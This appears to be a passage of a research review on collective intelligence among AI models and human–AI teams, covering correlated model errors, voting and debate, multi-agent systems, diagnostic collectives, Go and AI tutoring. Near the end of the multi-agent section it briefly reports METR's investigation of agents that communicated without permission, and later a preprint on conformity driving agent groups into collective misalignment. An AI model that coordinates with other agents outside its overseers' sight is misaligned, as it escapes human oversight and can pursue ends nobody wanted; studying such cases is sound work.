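The spread is never negative, so the squared error of the mean can't exceed the members' average squared error. But the mean can still be less accurate than the best member's guess. For example, guesses of 40, 50 and 59 average just below 50, although one of them was almost exactly right.

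Disagreement alone doesn't make a group more accurate. If the neighbours had guessed 20, 50 and 95, the spread would have risen to 950 and the average squared error to 975, but the mean would still have been 55, off by 5.

### When members share their errors

Averaging works well when some members guess too high and others too low. If all the neighbours forget that there is a football final that evening, their guesses may all be too high, and asking more neighbours who have also forgotten won't help.

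The correlation between members' errors, ρ, measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose n estimates each have errors with variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The part in brackets on the right is the fraction of one estimate's variance that remains after averaging.

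| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

Averaging the answers of ten equally accurate AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of a single model's error variance, so the typical error shrinks by only a fifth. Adding another 90 such models would reduce the variance only to 60.4%. Two models with the same accuracy but an error correlation of 0.2 would leave 60%, slightly less than the hundred models.

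Members of a group can make correlated errors because they influence one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research showing that just seeing other people's predictions can make opinions less diverse and the group less accurate. Members who never communicate can also make correlated errors if they learned from similar material.

### How similar language models' errors are

Different companies' language models might seem like independent advisers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. (This 60% is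 a rate of agreement, so it can't stand in for ρ in the formula above.)

Some of the agreement is probably unavoidable, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore gain less from working together than you would expect from their individual scores.

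Shared errors also make models worse at checking one another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots.

### Forecasts by groups of models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a machine crowd, using models that are now long out of date. The researchers asked 12 language models for the probability of each of 31 events in a forecasting tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They compared the median of the models' forecasts with the median from the tournament's 925 human forecasters. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but with only 31 questions, the test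 could easily have missed a real difference.

The models also shared a bias. Their average forecast was well above 50%, although only about half of the events happened. Adding more models with that bias would not have removed it.

In a second study, two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, received the median human forecast. This improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better, apparently because the models gave the human forecasts the wrong weight.

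Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried to improve on simple averages by learning how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 questions whose answers came too late to be in any model's training data, the learned weights gave more accurate forecasts than any single model or simple average. But the models were much less accurate than a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes. This was true even when Douven used market prices from the dates when the models' training data ended.

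A group's accuracy also depends on which models are in it. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. Grok 4 was the hardest member of the best team to replace, although it was only the third most accurate model alone. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

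### Four ways to combine machines

Averaging works for numbers. For other tasks, developers mostly combine AI systems in four ways:

- voting: each system answers separately, and the most common answer wins
- debate: the systems read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote
- division of labour: each system does a different part of the task
- search: the systems make many attempts, and a check picks out one that works

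Majority voting magnifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If five models each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. When there are more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common. Asking the same model a hundred times and taking a vote won't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

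Searching for a correct answer by checking each attempt can succeed where voting fails. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts, a vote will usually choose that wrong answer. A reliable check will find a correct answer 89% of the time, because only one attempt has to be correct.

Debate is meant to let AI systems correct one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting by having five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, with debate results taken from the best version for each model.

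| Model | One copy | Five copies debate | Five copies vote without debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which agents update their beliefs by counting their peers' answers. If 60% of those answers are correct, an agent receives the correct answer 60% of the time, and on average its belief in that answer doesn't change. Debate can help if correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and the researchers got better results when they changed the debate to favour correct answers.

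Debate can also turn a shared mistake into a unanimous one. In an experiment with another set of questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found that five agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions after a debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Someone who trusted answers because they were unanimous would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

### Several agents against one at equal cost

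Five agents that debate for three rounds produce 15 answers and also read one another's. If they outperform one agent that answers once, the extra computing may be the reason. A fairer test gives the single agent the same amount of computing, either to think for longer or to answer several times and take a vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the group was compared with a set of independent answers instead. Across all 474 comparisons that used a set of independent answers or matched resources, the group did no better in 74%. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share across all research may be lower.

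Agents can also lose information when they pass messages to each other. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They gave single agents and groups the same reasoning budget. The single agent matched or beat the best group, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. Their explanation is that an agent's message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, and a summary may leave out something important.

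This argument assumes that a single agent can use all its material well. If the material is long or cluttered, several agents may do better by each reading part of it. In Zhao's experiments, longer lists of data made models less accurate, which suggests that this exception could matter in practice.

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for groups. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions, using up to about 20 times the computing needed for one answer. Voting scored 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model write answers, further copies read and improve them, and a final copy combines the results.

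Debate's lead of 1.3 percentage points over voting could easily be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is more convincing, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that the same method did about seven points worse than voting at equal cost. That experiment used the 8B version of Llama 3.1, which may be less able to combine other copies' answers.

### Tasks that suit a group

The task can matter more than the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 set-ups. They matched the total number of working steps, but not every aspect of computing use. The table shows the difference in average success between the groups and a single agent, from the worst kind of group to the best.

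| Task | Change in success relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read a company's regulatory filings while another searches the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the materials and a third did the crafting, although a single agent could have done all of this in three short steps.

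The best group for financial analysis had one agent directing the others and raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. The same arrangement halved success in the Minecraft task. A group of machines can therefore excel at one kind of work without the general ability that Woolley and colleagues looked for in groups of people.

Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The experiment used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's agents would exceed that success rate on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, groups of agents will now be useful mainly for harder tasks.

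According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents can improve accuracy when the agents have different information, when an outside check can distinguish good changes from bad ones, or when the agents are different models whose errors are less correlated.

Having different information helps only if the agents share it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five copies of a small model had to choose among four candidates. The facts they all had favoured a wrong candidate, and the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. The group chose the right candidate 18% of the time after debating and 8% of the time when it voted without debate. Both results were worse than the 25% expected from guessing, while a single copy with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time.

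The agents failed at collective memory. All five mentioned everything that each alone knew in only 6% of cases. Once an agent's four peers had all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that candidate only 4% of the time. Stronger models may share facts better, but there is little reason to divide the evidence when one agent can read all of it.

Even with a reliable outside check, developers have to choose between having a system make more attempts and having it work longer on each one. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, can follow a single line of work or divide a problem among several agents. Dividing the problem worked much better for Gemini 3 but worse for GPT-5 and two Claude models, so a developer would need to test both methods again after changing models.

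The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones. The study didn't measure how much the models' errors differed, so it can't confirm that differences in their errors explain the result.

Coordination can also serve ends that nobody wanted, as METR's August 2026 investigation of agents that had communicated without permission showed.

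## The argument that machine collective intelligence can enhance human intelligence

Some researchers think machines could help people share what each of them knows, although groups of AI agents often fail to do this themselves. Riedl and De Cremer (2025), in *AI for collective intelligence*, argue that AI can "enhance a group's collective intelligence" by supporting the group's memory, attention and reasoning.

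Supporters use several names for this idea, but usually not "machine collective intelligence". *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI has the most potential when it connects human creativity and wisdom with machines' ability to compute and organise, rather than when it acts alone. In Big Think, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg hopes for a "collective superintelligence" that keeps people involved. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could support the memory of human teams and "augment and diversify human knowledge". Brookings' *The most important question when designing AI* (2024) proposes judging every AI design by whether it enhances collective intelligence, and finds that existing large systems don't meet this standard.

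Most of these proposals put AI into groups of people. The version that starts from groups of machines needs four premises:

- groups of machines produce knowledge that people lack
- people can take up that knowledge
- taking it up improves their judgment or their cooperation
- the gain outweighs the costs

Much of the evidence comes from a single machine, so it supports a conclusion about groups of machines only by analogy.

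### Better with the machine, or better without it

A driver with satellite navigation finds an unfamiliar address faster than one without it. But if the device breaks, she may be no better at finding her way around the city than she was before she used it, and perhaps worse.

Cui and Yasseri make the weaker claim that people and machines have complementary abilities and can together surpass what either could do alone. The stronger claim is that people themselves come to think better, so that some of the gain remains when they stop using the machine.

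The weak claim can be true even if nobody learns anything. When a program combines a doctor's diagnosis with a machine's, the patient benefits whether or not the doctor sees the result. To test the strong claim, researchers have to retest people without the machine, which few experiments do.

### Diagnoses by physicians and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses that the Max Planck Society described. Physicians on an online platform had read 2,133 written cases and ranked the likely diagnoses. Experts had already approved the correct answer to each case. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

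A program then combined the lists. It converted every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that different names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. A diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on other cases. The example below uses equal weights and invented answers.

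| | Gout | Joint infection | Lupus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Model A | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | 1.33 | 2 | 1.5 |

Joint infection wins, although only one of the three put it first.

Groups of both physicians and models did better than single physicians, single models, and groups of only one kind. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

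Zöller and colleagues explain this by the kinds of mistakes each side made. The table shows how often one side left the correct diagnosis off its list, and how often the other side listed it in those cases. The ranges cover the five models.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who had it instead | Share of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
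| A language model | 34–54% | Five physicians | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | A language model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians | 22% | A language model | 17–32% |

When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong diagnosis, but a physician and a model did so less often. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, a mixed group's wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, while its correct answers all support the same one.

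This is good evidence for the weak claim, even in its demanding version, where the team must beat its better member. But the physicians and models never saw each other's answers, so the physicians could not trust the AI too much or too little. A hospital that showed doctors the combined list would still have to find out whether they used it well.

The cases were also written summaries, which the platform may have chosen partly for their teaching value. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics. The models they tested are now old, and adding a physician helped the best model least, so today's models might benefit even less from one.

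### Whether groups of machines know things people don't

The five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. In roughly 4% to 7% of all cases, individual models also found a diagnosis that five physicians had all missed. Those physicians lacked this knowledge, though the experts who wrote the cases had it.

OpenAI's mathematics release goes further, because nobody knew the proofs before the model produced them. However, the manuscripts came from one model, so they show that a machine can discover things but not how much a group of machines would add.

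*Superminds Test* (2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent only if it does better than its best member working alone. The five diagnostic models met that standard with their combined top five diagnoses, which included the correct one more often than any single model's top five did. Their combined first choice did not meet it, because it was only about as accurate as the best model's. The extra models would therefore help a doctor looking for possibilities to investigate, but would add almost nothing if the patient were simply treated for the first diagnosis on the list.

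*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites a 2026 preprint by De Marzo and colleagues, who report that conformity can lead a group of AI agents into collective misalignment even if each agent is aligned (behaves as intended) when alone. One remedy is to have the agents answer separately and let a program combine their answers, as in the diagnostic study. This works for a list of diseases but would be harder for a long engineering project, where agents have to build on one another's work.

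### Whether people can take up what machines know

Giving people access to a machine's knowledge may change very little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Researchers randomly gave half of them a language model in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The model evidently had useful information that the physicians mostly failed to get or didn't believe.

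*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases. The clinician and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either AI-assisted group. Working with the AI therefore brought clinicians' scores closer to the AI's, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on what it could do alone.

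The 2026 inventory experiment comes closer to the full argument because the advice came from two machines, a planning algorithm and a language model. But the researchers scored people who were still using the advice, so the gain supports only the weak claim.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give AI answers too much weight. Suppose a doctor thinks a fracture is 50% likely, looks at a blurry X-ray and raises her estimate to 70%. An AI using only the same X-ray also arrives at 70%. Its answer adds no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 70%. If she treats the answer as separate evidence, she will become about 84% sure. If five AI models give the same answer and she counts each as separate evidence, she will be over 99% sure.

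Kong, Lyu and colleagues at MIT call this mistake correlation neglect. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (November 2026) describes their mathematical model of it. In the model, when the person and the AI have much of the same information and the person doesn't realise it, the team can do worse than either alone. A more capable AI makes the problem worse because its agreement seems to be stronger evidence. Some distrust of the AI can partly offset the mistake. The work is theoretical and doesn't measure how often doctors make this mistake, but a group of similar machines would give them more chances to make it.

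#### Learning when to believe the machine

Perhaps people use AI badly in experiments because the experiments give them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

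The table shows how the teams compared with their better member, using the same measure as the meta-analysis.

| Condition | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations seem to help when people can find out which of them were right, and to mislead when they can't. But only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, the interval for their effect includes zero, and no study randomly assigned which participants got feedback. Berger and colleagues, who revised their analysis in August 2026, call for experiments that do this.

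If learning depends on feedback, the kind of task will limit what people can learn. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to find out whether a shadow was a tumour.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players study with AI programs and then compete without them, so the game is a natural test of the strong claim. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and similar programs became available to players in 2017.

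Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a strong Go program, simulated 10,000 continuations for every move. The researchers compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

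A move that KataGo prefers is very likely to be a good one, because programs of its kind are far stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. This makes it less of a concern that KataGo might simply reward players for imitating the similar programs they study.

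#### Learning or copying

The players might have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program, and suggests copying as a possible explanation.

Shin and colleagues checked whether players had only memorised KataGo's moves. About 60% of moves differed from its first choice, and these improved too. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line also improved, even though a memorised sequence would no longer apply, as did play in moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position not found in any earlier game in the data.

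The checks are better at ruling out simple recitation than copying in general. Go programs usually show several good moves, so a player could have memorised the second-best one. Still, a player who recognises which pattern suits an unfamiliar position has learned something, much as human players learned from their teachers.

#### How much novelty explains

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their records. This move came earlier after the programs arrived, even though you would expect it to come later every year as the records grow.

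These new moves also improved more than other moves, by 1.11 points on the quality index compared with 0.60. Before the programs, they scored 0.61 points lower than comparable other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 points lower. This fits the idea that AI encouraged players to experiment more successfully. But a game has only one such move among its first 60, so the extra 0.51 points raise the average by less than 0.01. If novelty explains much of the overall improvement, it must do so through the positions that the new moves led to.

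#### Whether AI caused the improvement

A natural experiment makes it less likely that better training or stronger competition explains the rise in the quality of play around 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

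Go therefore supports the strong claim, within limits. The players learned from individual programs. Even AlphaGo Zero, which trained by playing against itself, was not a group of systems combining what they know, so Go supports the argument about machine groups only by analogy. Professionals also have strong reasons to study hard, and they can use a program to evaluate a move within seconds. Nobody has shown that getting better at Go makes them better at anything else.

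*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tested whether researchers can extract a machine's knowledge of chess and teach it to people. It distinguishes knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only machines have, such as the knowledge behind a surprising move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. The researchers looked for machine-only concepts in AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess, and taught them to four grandmasters, who all then did better on positions that used the concepts. The strong claim depends on this kind of teaching, but the study tested it with only four players and, again, one machine.

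### Helping people work together

Machines can also help a group by changing how its members interact. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes experiments in which 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' colours. The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour.

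Groups often got stuck with a clash somewhere even though every player had picked the colour that caused the fewest clashes with their own neighbours. To remove the remaining clash, someone had to briefly choose a worse colour so that others would change theirs.

In some games, the researchers replaced three players with simple programs, or bots. The bots chose the colour that minimised their own clashes, except that some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put them in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones. Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only bots that were random 10% of the time and in the best-connected positions clearly helped.

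| | People only | With these three bots |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved within five minutes | 20 of 30 | 17 of 20 |
| Median time | 232 seconds | 103 seconds |

A test across all the conditions suggested that luck alone was unlikely to explain the differences (p = 0.024). This matters because, with nine combinations, one may look good by luck. A further 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, solved the game about as quickly, which makes the finding more credible.

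The bots also changed how people played with each other. Players with many connections began to act slightly more randomly, while those with few connections acted less randomly. Persistent conflicts ended sooner, even between people who were not directly connected to a bot. Bots that never acted randomly made people more rigid, and the most random bots destabilized the whole network.

These bots knew nothing that the players didn't, so the experiment shows that machines can improve human cooperation, but not that machine knowledge can. Because the bots stayed until the end of the game, the experiment also doesn't show whether the players would have coordinated better after the bots left.

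*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a later experiment in which 1,024 people repeatedly decided whether to contribute to a shared benefit. When bots changed the connections between players, the cooperation rate rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, although it usually declines in such games.

Brookings describes a more ambitious method by Westby and Riedl, who built a "digital twin" of each member of a team solving a mystery. The twins used only the team's chat messages, yet outperformed the human teams by 11% on average. In simulations, performance rose by 16% when players received prompts, such as advice to ask a teammate about a clue, though real teams may take advice less readily than simulated ones.

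### The Habermas Machine and Rosenberg's objection

Some groups need to agree on what they want before they can coordinate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system selects the winner of this simulated vote, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

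More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. The mediators were fellow participants, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

Rosenberg doesn't name this system, but he objects to systems of its kind. He calls it "profoundly foolish" to collect people's views through automated surveys and interviews and let AI distil them into conclusions. In his view, people are not data points, and their intelligence lies partly in how they respond to one another. A discussion can produce a solution that nobody had in mind at the start.

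The objection partly applies to the Habermas Machine. Its users read and criticise the group's statement, so they do more than fill in a survey, but they never talk to one another directly. They might agree on a statement without learning why others in the group disagree. But direct conversation can also work badly. Rosenberg himself writes that discussion works best with four to seven people and becomes a series of monologues with ten or twelve.

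His own solution splits a large group into small conversations and puts an AI agent in each. The agents carry points from one conversation to another and add no information of their own. In one study, groups of 35 people answered IQ-test questions this way and scored 128, compared with 115 for a conventional method of pooling individual answers. In another, groups of 25 sports fans correctly predicted 31 of 50 basketball games (62%) against the betting spread, a handicap that makes each game close to a coin flip. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 31 right about 6% of the time.

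Rosenberg did this research with colleagues at Unanimous AI and researchers at Carnegie Mellon, so the approach needs independent tests. The approach answers his own objection, because people still do the reasoning. It also moves away from the idea that machines supply knowledge people lack.

### More good stories, less variety

An AI that improves each person's work can make a group's work less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked without AI, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Other people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

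Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI scored about 8% higher for novelty, and the less creative writers gained most. However, stories by writers with access to AI ideas were about 9% to 11% more similar to one another than stories written without them. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, but a publisher choosing among all the stories would have had less variety.

Less variety could also weaken mixed groups. If every physician consulted the same model before giving a diagnosis, the diagnostic groups could lose some of the advantage that Zöller and colleagues found. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* warns that adding AI doesn't necessarily make a group more diverse.

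Using different models or collecting people's own answers first could help preserve variety. The story study again used only one model, GPT-4, and several dissimilar models might have suggested a wider range of stories. Variety also doesn't always fall. In the Go study, players' moves became more like the program's, but players also left familiar sequences sooner, even when the new move wasn't the program's first choice.

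### Skills after the AI is gone

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues directly tested the strong claim. Almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version or no AI. The tutoring version avoided giving away answers and instead gave hints that teachers had helped design. All the students then took an exam without AI.

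| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice scores support the weak claim, but the exam scores contradict the strong one. Students who used the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answers. The tutoring version avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students without AI, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high.

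The results may differ from those in Go because people used the machines for different purposes. Go players study with a program to prepare for games they must play alone, whereas the students could use the chatbot to finish an exercise. Professional players are also far more motivated than most teenagers doing mathematics exercises.

One school experiment can't settle how AI affects learning, and few studies can test cause and effect. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 (3%) that could, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

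People may also lose skills too slowly for a short study to detect. Bainbridge's plant operators became less skilled over years of watching the automation work. An experiment lasting a few weeks could measure the benefits of AI but miss most of this decline.

### How well each premise holds up

None of the studies above tested the whole argument directly. A direct test would randomly assign people to work with a group of machines, a single machine or none, and test everyone without AI months later. The weak claim has good support, especially when a program combines the answers. The best support for the strong claim comes from studies of board games and single machines.

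| Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Groups of machines produce knowledge that people lack | Likely in some fields. Machines clearly do, but the most striking discoveries came from single models, and grouping them has added only modest gains. |
| People can take up that knowledge | Sometimes. Go players did, while physicians with a chatbot mostly didn't. Quick feedback and the chance to practise probably help. |
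| Taking it up improves judgment or cooperation | Well supported for judgment in Go, and little tested elsewhere. The bots improved cooperation without supplying any knowledge. |
| The gain outweighs the costs | Unproven. Using AI to study looks much safer than letting it do the work, but nobody has measured the long-term loss of skill and variety against the gains. |
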